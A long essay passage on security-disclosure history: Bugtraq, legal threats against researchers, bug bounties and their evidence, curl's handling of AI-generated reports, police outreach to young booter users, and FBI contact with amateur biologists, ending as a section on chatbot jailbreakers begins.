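Bugtraq stopped in 2021, after a slow decline as companies began paying for flaws and working with the people who found them. Security researcher Jonathan Brossard revived it in August 2026. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* quoted his promise of "full disclosure, researcher-first, no corporate filter".

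### Lawyers

Companies that didn't want a flaw published could also threaten to sue. In 2000 a music-industry group offered a prize to anyone who could remove the hidden marks it planned to put in recordings to prevent copying. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and some colleagues succeeded. They gave up any claim to the prize because accepting it meant keeping their method secret.

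In April 2001 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a music industry group, warned Edward Felten and his colleagues in a letter that presenting their paper on defeating its music watermarks could make them liable under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against getting round copy protection. They withdrew the paper from a conference that month and later sued for the right to publish. The industry said it had never intended to take them to court. They presented the paper in August, four months late, by which time the threat had made it famous.

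In July 2005, Michael Lynn planned to tell the Black Hat security conference that attackers could take control of Cisco's routers, the machines that direct traffic around the internet. Cisco and Lynn's employer, Internet Security Systems, tried to stop the talk, and Cisco had the pages about it torn out of the conference book. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. The companies went to court, and he agreed not to discuss the subject again, but copies of his slides soon spread online.

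In both cases the threat drew attention to what it was meant to hide. But people remember these cases because the researchers fought back. A hobbyist who got a similar letter, had no lawyer and deleted the file would have left no trace, so there is no good way to count such people.

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking law against people doing good-faith security research. The policy covered people who accessed a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, took care to avoid harm, and used what they learned mainly to make things safer. It did not cover finding flaws in order to extort money from the owner.

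The policy helps a hobbyist who tests someone else's website, but it doesn't bind state prosecutors, foreign governments or companies that want to sue. It also covers getting into computers, not publishing what you find, so it would do little for Marta, who tested the recipe program on her own laptop and worries about what happens after she posts the exploit.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

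The site that hosts the code can matter more than the law to someone in Marta's position. In early March 2021, attackers were breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world through flaws that Microsoft had just patched. About a week after the patch, a Vietnamese researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted proof-of-concept exploit code on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. GitHub removed it within hours.

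Some researchers accused GitHub, which Microsoft owns, of protecting its owner's product while hosting plenty of exploits for other companies' software. GitHub replied that the flaw was recent and that attackers were actively using it. Many servers were still unpatched, so there was a reasonable case for removing the exploit regardless of who made the software.

GitHub then asked for comments and published a new rule in June 2021. The rule explicitly allowed people to post exploits and malware for research, but banned using the site as part of an attack in progress, for example by delivering malware to victims from a GitHub page. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub could still restrict access to code the rule would otherwise allow, and authors could appeal.

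This resembles the distinction between publishing harmful code and spreading it, which the Ukrainian police ignored when they seized VX Heavens. The exception for widespread abuse made most sense when it took skill to write an exploit from a patch, because removing a public exploit could then give administrators a few more days to patch. Removing one may now delay an attacker with a good AI model by less than an hour.

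## Bug bounties and what paying exploit writers changed

A company that didn't want its flaws published on Bugtraq could send the finder a lawyer's letter or offer money. Paying has since become normal, and Google alone paid finders $10 million in 2023. There is good evidence that paying gets more flaws reported, but hardly any that it turned would-be attackers into people who report flaws, as supporters of bug bounties often say.

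### No more free bugs

In October 1995 Netscape, whose browser most web users then had, offered cash to anyone who found a serious security flaw in a test version of its next release. Few companies copied the idea. In 2004 Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, began offering $500 and a T-shirt for each critical flaw. Some hackers, including one known as rain forest puppy, disliked the idea of being paid for flaws.

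In 2007 CanSecWest, a security conference in Vancouver, started a contest called Pwn2Own, in which anyone who broke into a laptop got to keep it. ("Pwn" is hacker slang for taking control of a machine.) Charlie Miller, who had worked for the US National Security Agency, won a MacBook in 2008 through a flaw in Apple's Safari browser. He had brought two flaws, but the rules allowed him only one win, so he saved the other, which left Safari users exposed for another year, and won with it in 2009.

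At the 2009 conference Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov, all well-known professional researchers, declared "No More Free Bugs". They argued that finding flaws was hard work with a market value, and that software companies paid their own security staff but expected outsiders to work for nothing. Miller had once sold a flaw to a US government agency for $50,000. Dai Zovi added that people who reported flaws without a contract were taking a legal risk as a favour to the company.

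None of the exploit writers was threatening to attack anybody. If companies didn't pay them, they could sell the flaws they had found to someone else or keep them, as Miller had done with his.

Google began paying for reports of flaws in its Chrome browser in January 2010, and Mozilla raised its reward to $3,000 that summer. Around 2012 two start-ups, Bugcrowd and HackerOne, began running bounties for other companies, which let little-known firms offer them too.

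By then many hackers of the 1990s had been respectable for years, and Coleman and Goerzen write that these hackers helped to develop bounty programmes. The hackers had earned most of their respectability when almost nobody paid for flaws, so bounties were more a result of it than a cause.

### From report to payment

If the company behind Marta's recipe program had a bounty, she would start with its rules, which set out what products she may test and how. Many bounty rules also contain a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or prosecute people who test in good faith and stay within the rules.

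She would then send a private report. The free data-transfer tool curl, which has billions of installations, paid for reports of security flaws until early 2026. Its lead developer described how the project handled them in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Somebody on the seven-person security team usually replied within an hour. The team dismissed most reports and moved those that described ordinary bugs to the public bug tracker. For the few real vulnerabilities, the team and the finder agreed on the severity and worked out a first patch.

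The size of a reward normally depends on how severe the flaw is, so finders and companies often argue about severity. Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets anything. The Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded scheme for free software, paid only after the volunteers who maintained a program had fixed the flaw and published a notice about it. According to the scheme's policy (HackerOne, 2026), 80% of each reward went to the finder and 20% to the maintainers.

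Marta would give up control over publication in return for the money. Under rain forest puppy's policy she could publish if the company ignored her, but a bounty hunter who does that can expect to lose the reward. Invitation-only programmes often forbid hunters even to mention that the programme exists. Google's more open rules let finders ask to make a report public, though Google can refuse, and Chrome reports become public automatically 14 weeks after the fix.

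A company that is slow to fix its software can therefore use a bounty to buy silence. Marta could still turn down the money and publish, but she might also lose safe-harbour protection.

### What hunters earn and what they want

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), the first careful study of bounties, examined three years of payments for Chrome and Firefox. Google had spent about $580,000 on 501 rewards, an average of under $1,200 each. Mozilla had spent about $570,000 on 190, an average of $3,000 each. Outsiders found roughly a quarter of the flaws that Google and Mozilla patched and announced in the two browsers in that period.

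Finifter and colleagues judged that bug bounties, at less than $200,000 a year per browser, were cheaper than employing people to find the same flaws. The rewards were a poor living for the finders, since the typical recipient had earned only one.

Later work found the same pattern on a larger scale. Ryan Ellis and colleagues studied the labour market for bugs in a 2018 book chapter. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) summarised their finding as a few experts taking most of the money while everyone else competes for the little that remains, and compared bounty hunting for a living to quitting your job to play poker. CEPR, a network of economists, has pointed out that the best hunters also get invitations to private programmes, where they have fewer rivals.

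In *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens interviewed bounty hunters and concluded that they were gig workers who carried most of the risk. A hunter can spend a month on a flaw and earn nothing because somebody else reported it the day before, whereas a salaried tester would be paid for the month.

To find out why people hunt for bugs, Akgul and colleagues surveyed two groups, of 56 and 159 hunters, and interviewed 24. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023) they reported that money mattered most, but hunters also deeply valued the chance to learn. Reputation mattered much less, which earlier researchers hadn't expected. The main complaints were that the staff who graded reports replied slowly and argued over how serious a flaw was. Hunters also said safe harbours were important to them.

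People who care mostly about reputation may not become bounty hunters, because a private report is a bad way to get famous. Virus writers who wanted to see their names in anti-virus programs would probably have answered questions about their motives differently from bounty hunters.

### Who the money reached

A bug bounty can go to three kinds of people: those who would have reported the flaw for nothing, those who would never have looked for one without the money, and those who would otherwise have used the flaw to hurt people or sold it to somebody who would. Only payments to the third group support the claim that bounties move people from harm to reporting.

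Many people would have reported bugs for nothing, since Bugtraq ran for years on unpaid work. Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed private data from HackerOne, where Ng worked, and estimated that a 10% rise in rewards brought only 1% to 2% more valid reports. They concluded that hunters worked largely for reasons other than money. They also found bounties cost-effective for companies, which suited HackerOne, but a weak response to pay is not an obvious selling point for a company that handles the payments.

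*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) provides evidence from Google that money attracts newcomers. After Google raised its rewards, by up to 200% for the most serious flaws, reports of high-value flaws increased significantly, and both veterans and new researchers contributed to the rise. Some of the newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes, since hunters tend to move to programmes where easy flaws remain. That would benefit Google without increasing the overall number of people who report flaws.

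None of these studies looked for would-be attackers. The surveys covered people who had already chosen to report flaws, and the payment records show what people found but not what they would have done with it without a bounty. A proper test would follow young hackers with and without access to a bounty, or ask convicted hackers whether they had first tried to sell the flaws they found to the software's maker.

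The effect is also likely to be small, because bounties pay for new flaws, which script kiddies don't have and most virus writers never needed. Dark Avenger, for example, would have had nothing to sell to Microsoft. At most, bounties could divert the small minority who can find new flaws themselves.

### The higher bidder

Members of that minority have another buyer. Exploit brokers buy flaws in secret and resell them, mainly to governments, which use them to break into phones and computers. A flaw loses its value once it is patched, so the brokers don't tell the software's maker. In 2019 the broker Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for a way into Android phones that needed no mistake by the owner. Apple and Google each raised their top reward to about $1 million that year. Paganini (2026), in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, reported that Google's maximum for Android had reached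 $1.5 million, still well below Zerodium's 2019 price.

The gap between broker prices and bounties is smaller than it looks, because brokers advertise prices for complete, reliable attacks that nobody else has, while a bounty will often pay something for a convincing report of one flaw. Still, hunters who could sell to a broker but choose a bounty give up money, presumably because they care who uses their work or want to be able to talk about it afterwards. Bounties make it easier for them to act on that preference, but are much less likely to attract somebody who only wants the best price.

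Critics of bounties also worry that money crowds out curiosity. In a small experiment in 1971, the psychologist Edward Deci paid students to solve puzzles, and once he stopped paying, they spent less of their free time on the puzzles than before. If hackers respond the same way, a bounty could lead someone who pokes at odd software for fun to look only where there's a reward, and to stop when the reward ends.

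The bug hunters Akgul studied chose programmes partly by their chances of finding something, so money affected where they looked. But they still valued learning, and nobody seems to have compared hunters before and after their first payment. The curl project has since stopped paying, which provides a rough test of how payment affects hunters.

### curl stops paying

Before chatbots, just writing a believable report took skill and days of work. During 2025, curl's maintainers received more and more reports describing functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to less than 5%, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), an article on a Russian Linux news site.

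According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg first tried to keep the bounty and get rid of the bad reports. He made people declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banned users came back the next day with new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. The curl project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 because it had concluded that the hope of a payout was part of why people sent junk.

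Reports to curl increased after it stopped paying for them, which suggests that pay was not the main reason people reported flaws. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than before the flood. In May Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted him saying that reports were arriving more than once a day and that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by October invented reports had practically disappeared, and that every one of the hundreds of reports received in recent months had involved AI.

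People evidently report flaws in curl without being paid. But they may not be the same people who reported flaws before, and AI has made flaws so easy to find that public credit may now be enough reward. So curl's experience is only weak evidence against crowding out.

The effect of ending the bounty on the quality of reports is also uncertain, because AI models were improving at the same time. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. Google, however, was still paying for flaws in its open-source software in the autumn of 2026, and on 1 October it paused that programme because of automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, gave the rewards as $100 to $31,337. Rewards that large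 make it worthwhile to submit many reports that are probably wrong. Better models probably explain most of the improvement at curl, and ending the bounty probably deterred some people who were submitting guesses in the hope of a reward.

Good reports have proved nearly as exhausting as bad ones, because someone must read and check each one. In July curl accepted no vulnerability reports so that its maintainers could take a holiday. Then, from 26 October, it told people to post all but the serious flaws in public. Stenberg conceded in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this would give attackers slightly longer to exploit them, but he hoped that strangers would help with the work. The project could no longer keep up with private reports, so it ended up close to full disclosure for more than 90% of the reports it received.

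In November, an automated scanner run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email and rated 44 of them low severity. curl had asked to be included in the scanning. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that otherwise somebody else would probably have found the same issues and reported them separately. If a company's scanner can report this many minor flaws at once, there seems little reason to pay amateurs for them.

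### Newcomers lose their way in

Other programmes have kept paying but become choosier about whom they deal with. The team behind Node.js, which runs much of the web's server software, received more than 30 reports in the month to 15 January 2026, many of them poor. It decided to accept reports through HackerOne only from people with a good enough HackerOne score. From 19 February, newcomers with no score had to contact the team on a chat server instead (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, Node.js, 2026). The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded Node.js's rewards, stopped taking submissions in March because AI was finding flaws faster than volunteers could fix them.

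In July GitHub replaced its public reward of $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical flaw with a fixed $10,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Researchers in its invitation-only group can still earn $30,000 or more. GitHub (2026) denied that it was shutting out newcomers, since those without a track record can send up to four reports to prove themselves.

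These are sensible ways to reduce junk reports, but they fall hardest on newcomers, the group for whom there is decent evidence that money makes a difference. A talented seventeen-year-old whose first four reports are clumsy may now be shut out. But that teenager also has AI tools that Miller didn't have in 2008, so the first report may well be better than it would have been without them. Nobody has yet counted how many beginners the new rules turn away.

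### The end of decomp.dev

AI has also disrupted hobbies in which nobody expected payment. Decompiling a video game means recreating its source code from the finished program, usually so that people can modify the game or run it on a new machine. Decompiling a game used to take a group of volunteers years. The website decomp.dev hosted their tools and showed how much of each game they had finished.

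On 15 October 2026 the administrator, Encounter, announced that the site was closing because AI had broken the community side of the hobby. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reported that people with AI subscriptions were taking half-finished projects, having a model complete them and publishing the results as their own versions. Encounter called these copies "hostile forks" and said their makers contributed little or nothing to the original projects. Others rushed out barely working versions of games that volunteers were still rebuilding. Encounter admitted that the progress counter, meant to keep people motivated, had become a number for users with spare AI tokens to push up.

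Decompiling a game is legally murky but does not harm anybody's computer, so this is only indirect evidence about people who build dangerous software. In both cases, beginners learned what a group considered unacceptable while getting its help. Beginners in the virus scene needed the groups' magazines and the advice of older members, and picked up the custom against spreading viruses along with the techniques. Beginners at decomp.dev also needed people with skills they lacked. Somebody who can finish a game alone in a weekend has no such reason to join a group or to care what it thinks of him.

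The hostile forks suggest that this has already happened, though one administrator's complaint doesn't show how common they are. The hobby itself is thriving, with new projects appearing constantly on Reddit. The closure was also only partial, as decomp.dev switched off its public index but will keep the records of existing projects (Radar Digital, *AI game ports divide preservation communities*, 2026). But McClure's *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (2026) reported that some other decompilation communities had given up altogether.

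## Police outreach to young hackers and amateur biologists

Most of the young people the police deal with can't find software flaws, so bug bounties are no use to them. British and Dutch police have instead tried warnings, home visits, workshops and placements at computer firms. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these far better than the effect of prosecuting virus writers, largely because so many young people commit the same offence, which costs little to commit.

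### Booters

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with so much traffic that nobody can use its connection. A month's subscription usually costs $10 to $20, and the customer only has to enter a target. The attacks typically last five to ten minutes and rarely disrupt a well-protected website, but they can disconnect an opponent from an online game. Teenagers have also used them to interrupt online exams at school.

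Booter operators run their services for money. Most earn very little, though the journalist Brian Krebs reported that the two men behind a booter called vDOS had made more than $600,000 in two years. Many of their customers are young gamers who have built nothing themselves. Neither group is much like Marta, who wrote her own exploit and didn't want to be paid for it. The customers are close in age to the younger virus writers, and many of them also do it for fun. But a warning that deters a bored gamer from renting an attack may not work on someone who is proud of their own code.

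Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), measured how police action affected the number of attacks. Many booters bounce their traffic off badly configured servers. Researchers at Cambridge run decoys of these servers, which record the target and time of each attack that uses them, and Collier and colleagues had five years of these records. From November 2017 they also collected the running totals of attacks that booters display to impress customers. A few booters had obviously inflated their totals (one started counting at 150,000), but the attack counts from both sources fell at the same times.

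They then worked out how many attacks to expect each week between June 2016 and April 2019, allowing for the rising trend and for the time of year, since attacks go up in the school holidays. They found five periods when the number was well below this, and each began around the time of a widely reported event:

| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
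| A British court sentences a 19-year-old over vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, then the biggest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A US court sentences an author of Mirai, software behind some record-breaking attacks, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues looked for drops in attacks first and then for explanations, so some of these matches could be luck. About a dozen arrests, sentences and takedowns took place in those years, so any drop would have fallen close to one. The differences between countries are better evidence that the police had an effect. After the Webstresser takedown, for instance, attacks fell in several countries, but attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%. Dutch police had led the operation, and the attackers were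 probably taking revenge.

Collier and colleagues concluded that court cases had no consistent effect, although the 40% drop makes sentencing look like the most effective measure. The drop varied a lot between countries, and other events that autumn may have disrupted the market. No significant drop followed when the British operator of another booter, Titanium Stresser, got two years in April 2017, a harsher punishment than the suspended sentence in the vDOS case.

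The HackForums closure took the fewest resources of the five and had the longest-lasting effect. The owner removed the section after a phone call with an FBI agent. It had been the main place where booters advertised, so they became harder to find. Users had also compared services there and reassured one another that there was nothing much wrong with using them.

The December 2018 operation changed the market as well as the number of attacks. It closed two of the three biggest booters and left the third with about 60% of the business. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the same operation in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They too found only a temporary reduction, and saw one booter quickly reopen at a new address.

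### Warnings in search results

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters. The adverts warned that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. In the first month, Google showed them about 12,700 times and 517 people clicked. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds.

Attacks on British targets had grown throughout 2017, at a little over half the American rate. They stopped growing while the adverts ran, even as growth in the United States sped up. Growth in Britain resumed a couple of months after the adverts ended. Collier and colleagues thought the adverts had mostly put off newcomers, who had heard that using a booter was more or less legal.

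This is an impressive result for the price, but it comes from only one country, Britain. The adverts started in the same month as the sentencing in the vDOS case. The agency was also visiting young people at home and running workshops, and these might have produced some or all of the effect.

Dutch police copied the idea in 2021 and tested which wording worked best. *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime* (Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon, 2022) compared four kinds of message; Klijnsoon worked for the Dutch police. Google showed the adverts about 71,000 times over 14 weeks, and roughly 6% of those displays led to a click. The most popular kind appealed to the reader's conscience about other players, for example by asking whether they wanted their friends to be unable to play. A click doesn't mean that somebody changed their mind, and some people probably clicked because they found it funny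 that the police were advertising to them.

Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, then checked whether the adverts reduced attacks. They studied seven campaigns: two in the Netherlands, followed by one each in Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. They compared attacks in each country before and during its campaign with attacks in similar countries that had no adverts, such as Germany and France. Five campaigns made no clear difference. Attacks fell by 36% in Portugal and rose by about 30% during the second Dutch campaign.

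One rise and one fall across seven campaigns looks a lot like chance. A real effect might have been hard to see, because the decoy servers record the victim's country, while the adverts reach people in the attacker's country. According to one booter's records, just under half the attacks on Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands. But the British adverts faced the same difficulty. The wording may have mattered, since the British adverts all threatened legal consequences, while some of the others appealed to the reader's better nature. I would still trust the results of the seven campaigns more than the British result, and I suspect that police home visits caused some of the effect credited to the British adverts.

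### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating at the time. Police arrested six people in the United States and an 18-year-old in Britain. In May 2023 they seized 13 more addresses. The NCA also set up fake booters, where anyone who registered was shown a warning. The agency announced this in March 2023 so that customers would wonder whether the next site they tried belonged to the police.

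*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks fell by 20% to 40% after the first round of booter seizures and were back to normal in about six weeks. The seizures' own effect may have been smaller, since attacks often drop around Christmas. The second round had no clear effect. All the booters seized in May returned, half of them within two days.

The researchers found mixed results, though some of them had helped the police monitor and rank the booters beforehand and might have been expected to judge the operation a success. Of the 48 booters in the first round, 23 never came back. Two of their operators openly gave up, and one advertised himself as a freelance programmer. The booters that reopened got 80% to 90% fewer visits than before. But the number of attacks recovered, which suggests that many customers went to other booters or found another method.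 The two biggest booters, which claimed over half of all attacks, survived both rounds.

The fake sites had about 7,000 visits over two months, and on their busiest day they got about a third as many visits as the seized and reopened booters combined. But people soon stopped visiting, and it is hard to say how many took the warning seriously.

Posts on HackForums had also changed. Five years earlier, people there had mostly scoffed at the idea that British police could catch anyone. After the takedowns, more of them worried about arrest, and few still claimed that booters were legal. Vu and colleagues admitted that there were few such posts, and some of the discussion was responding to posts by the NCA. Still, if users no longer believe that booting is legal, that could matter for longer than six weeks.

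### What the young offenders said

The National Crime Agency's *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017) drew on academic studies and interviews, all with people whom police had arrested or cautioned. The agency acknowledged that it had done few interviews. Many interviewees had started on websites about cheating in games or modifying them, according to BBC News' *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'*.

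Their motives resembled those Gordon had described. They mainly wanted the satisfaction of completing a challenge and a better reputation among their peers, and money was often secondary. Help Net Security's *What motivates youngsters to get into cybercrime?* quoted one of them, who had gone to prison for hacking and fraud, saying "it made me popular". The group seldom talked about the law. The Independent's *Teenagers require 'very little skill' to become cybercriminals, report reveals* reported that interviewees hadn't thought about the police until someone they knew, or had heard of, was arrested.

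In 2022 the National Crime Agency reported in *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* that little had changed, although young people now often learned to use the tools from videos before they joined a forum. Girls and women made up about 40% of British gamers but less than 1% of people referred to the police programme. Gordon had also found almost no women among virus writers.

Bada, Hutchings and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention*, surveyed people whom the police had visited, written to or invited to a workshop. Twenty-one people explained their motives, and they could give more than one. Thirteen cited fun, twelve an interesting challenge, ten improving their skills, eight proving themselves to others and five revenge. Only two mentioned money, and nobody mentioned politics.

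The survey also casts some doubt on the idea that the respondents simply didn't know the law. Fourteen of the 23 said they had thought that knocking online services offline was always illegal. But more than half said they had known little or nothing about the Computer Misuse Act, the main British law against hacking. They were recalling what they knew before a police officer explained the law to them, so neither answer is very reliable.

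### Cyber Choices

The British programme is now called Cyber Choices. According to the National Crime Agency's *Cyber Choices*, its aims include explaining the difference between legal and illegal activity and pointing people towards legal ways to use their skills. Regional and local police teams carry it out. They also speak at school assemblies and youth clubs, according to Southwark Council's *Cyber Choices Guidance*.

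Suppose a fifteen-year-old has paid for a few attacks on other players, and the police find his details in a booter's customer records. An officer visits him at home, usually with a parent there, and asks what he has been doing. The officer explains the Computer Misuse Act and mentions that the boy could lose his computer or go to prison. He may get a letter telling him to stop. The police may also invite him and a parent to a day-long workshop, where people from security companies talk about training and jobs. Other young people get help entering legal hacking competitions.

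Many of them first reacted to a police visit with surprise. One wrote afterwards that he "felt like an idiot". Parents were mostly supportive, though four of the eighteen who knew about the visit were angry.

Bada and colleagues surveyed people the agency had contacted to see whether the workshops did more good than the visits and letters. The agency posted the invitation to 182 people and offered small gifts, but only 23 gave usable answers. Their reported offending had fallen sharply, and 14 of the 20 who answered the question said they had done nothing harmful since. The 12 who had been to a workshop did no better than the rest, but with groups that small, the survey could have detected only a very large difference.

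People who were still breaking the law also had less reason to reply. Several of those who replied gave reasons for stopping that had nothing to do with the police. One had given up online games, another said he was too lazy, and a third had stopped before the police arrived, saying "they took a while to show up (years after)". Others credited the officers or said they had realised that they were hurting people. One of Gordon's virus writers had similarly quit after a victim confronted him. Two people in the workshop group had since found a job or an apprenticeship through it.

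A larger evaluation, the National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026), followed in January. Staff searched police records for 1,041 people referred to the programme between December 2017 and April 2025, of whom 842 were under 18. By September 2025, only six of the 1,041 (0.58%) had a proven offence under the Computer Misuse Act since their referral, while 144 (13.8%) had a proven offence of any kind.

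The agency pointed out that the second figure was less than half the national reoffending rates of 32.9% for juveniles and 25.8% for adults. But the national rates cover people who have already had a conviction, a caution or something similar. Cyber Choices also takes people on the fringes of cybercrime who may never have committed an offence. They would probably have had a lower rate even if no officer had visited them.

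The comparison is weaker still for hacking offences. The agency compared the programme's figure, which counts only offences in police records, with a study in which 1.14% of British teenagers reported persistent cyber offending. Teenagers can admit to things in a questionnaire that the police never hear about. In a separate National Crime Agency survey, 20% of children aged 10 to 16 did things that break the Computer Misuse Act, and hardly any of them can have a police record for it. The gap between the programme's figure and the study's may also be due to chance, because the programme had only six offenders and the agency's own margin of error, 0.3% to 1.3%, includes the 1.14%.

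The agency said that it had no comparison group and made no causal claims. It also said that its true success was likely to be higher than the figures suggested, which comes close to a causal claim. Bada and colleagues had recommended a randomised trial, in which chance decides who goes to a workshop and who gets a letter. Everyone would get one or the other, which would avoid the main objection the police might have, that some people would be left alone. The agency's list of possible improvements includes fixed follow-up periods and interviews with people who reoffend, but not a trial.

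The records still show who reoffended. The rate was highest, at 19%, among those aged 14 or 15 when they were referred, and none of the 56 people aged 25 or over reoffended, which fits the idea that people age out of offending. More than half of the 28 people with an earlier record for common assault reoffended, compared with 13% of the others. Those with assault records needed more than advice about hacking. People with a record for fraud also reoffended at a higher rate, though there were only 15 of them. The agency suggested a separate approach for those who wanted money, including supervised ways of earning it lawfully. Bug bounties could be one of these for the few who can find flaws.

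### Hack_Right

The Dutch programme Hack_Right is for young people who have already broken the law, and it can replace their punishment or add to it. Computer Weekly's *Young Dutch cyber criminals get re-education rather than jail time* reported in 2019 that the programme put them to work with the IT departments of private companies.

NL Times' *Young criminal hackers get assigned jobs at Dutch ICT firms* describes an early placement. Police took the boys out of school and made them hand over their computers. They had to write a security plan and a job application, and then spent their holidays working at a computer company. The prosecutor said the boys found it a great experience but also felt punished, because they lost their holidays. That seems a good combination, although prosecutors who helped set up a scheme are likely to speak well of it.

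The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Hack_Right* summarises an evaluation finished in 2021. Researchers interviewed 28 people about the first 14 pilots, including the participants and the staff who ran them. The content of the pilots varied by participant. Staff were generally satisfied, but participants were more critical.

The evaluation covered how Hack_Right ran, so it couldn't show whether the programme prevented reoffending, and 14 pilots, each slightly different, would have been too few to tell. Schiks, van 't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt (2024) wrote in *An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers?* that there was still no effective way to prevent reoffending among people who commit this kind of crime.

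Dutch police have since added a one-day event for people aged 12 to 25 who are interested in computers and sometimes break the rules. The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Keeping Young ICT Talent on the Right Path* describes another evaluation of the event's design and delivery, so it won't show whether the event keeps participants out of trouble either.

### The FBI and do-it-yourself biology

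The FBI tried to reach amateur biologists before any of them had hurt anyone, whereas police acted against booters after millions of attacks. Amateur, or do-it-yourself, biologists carry out laboratory work as a hobby, at home or in shared community laboratories. Most of it is simple, such as extracting DNA or getting bacteria to glow.

The relationship between police and amateur biologists started badly. In May 2004 Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, woke to find his wife dead of heart failure and called the emergency services. Kurtz made art about biotechnology, and the police who came noticed his laboratory equipment and petri dishes and called the FBI. Agents in protective suits searched the house and took away his computers, his books and his wife's body. The bacteria they found were harmless.

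Prosecutors charged Kurtz with mail and wire fraud, not terrorism, over how Robert Ferrell, a geneticist in Pittsburgh, had helped him buy about $250 worth of bacteria. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. In April 2008 a judge threw out the case against Kurtz. By then he had spent almost four years under indictment for something that had put nobody in danger, and amateur biologists had good reason to avoid the FBI.

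From about 2009 the FBI took a friendlier approach to amateur biologists. Agents who dealt with weapons of mass destruction went to their meetings and visited community laboratories. They encouraged members to get to know their local agent and to call if something worried them. In 2012 the bureau invited amateurs from several countries to a conference in California and paid for their travel.

Many American amateur laboratories welcomed the FBI's outreach, because an agent who had already seen their equipment was less likely to send in a team in protective suits. Others disliked the idea of reporting on fellow members to the police. European amateurs were particularly wary, since the FBI had no authority over them and they wondered what it wanted in return for buying their plane tickets.

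In 2011 amateur biologists meeting in London and San Francisco also agreed on two short codes of ethics of their own, one for Europe and one for North America. Both asked members to work safely, share what they learned and use biology only for peaceful purposes. Neither had any means of enforcement. Unlike the virus writers' custom, which mostly covered where a finished virus went, these codes also covered what people should make.

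The amateur biologists' codes of conduct treated openness as a safeguard, because when people share their work, others can notice if they are doing something foolish. That is reasonable for glowing bacteria, but it would be bad advice for anyone who worked out how to make a disease more dangerous, because publishing the method would give it to everybody. Exploit writers had been arguing over the same problem for years, but they could at least tell the software's maker and wait for a patch before publishing.

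In 2013 the Wilson Center, a think-tank in Washington, published a survey of 359 practitioners of do-it-yourself biology, only 8% of whom worked solely in a laboratory at home. This suggests that the popular picture of a loner growing germs in a garage is wrong for most respondents, though the survey probably missed people who fit that picture because they would be unlikely to reply.

Nobody can say whether the FBI's outreach to amateur biologists prevented anything. Researchers could count tens of thousands of booter attacks a week and watch the number fall and recover. But no amateur biologist was known to have attacked anybody before the FBI began its visits, so the number of known attacks couldn't fall. The record would look the same whether the outreach stopped a disaster or there was none to stop. A survey could at least compare laboratories that an agent had visited with those that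 hadn't met one, and ask members whether they would call the FBI about a colleague who frightened them.

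## People who jailbreak chatbots for fun

The FBI could find many amateur biologists through clubs that had laboratories, but people who jailbreak chatbots need only a web browser, so nobody has a list of them. AI companies have mostly tried to reach them by offering money, which some accepted. The best-known jailbreaker turned it down, partly because the companies wanted to keep the findings private.

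### Twenty-eight people in the first weeks

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and people were soon posting screenshots of it breaking its own rules. Inie and colleagues began their interviews in December. They contacted the people who posted most, asked each to suggest others, and stopped at 28 because new interviews were adding little. They also invited people to share their screens while attacking a chatbot.

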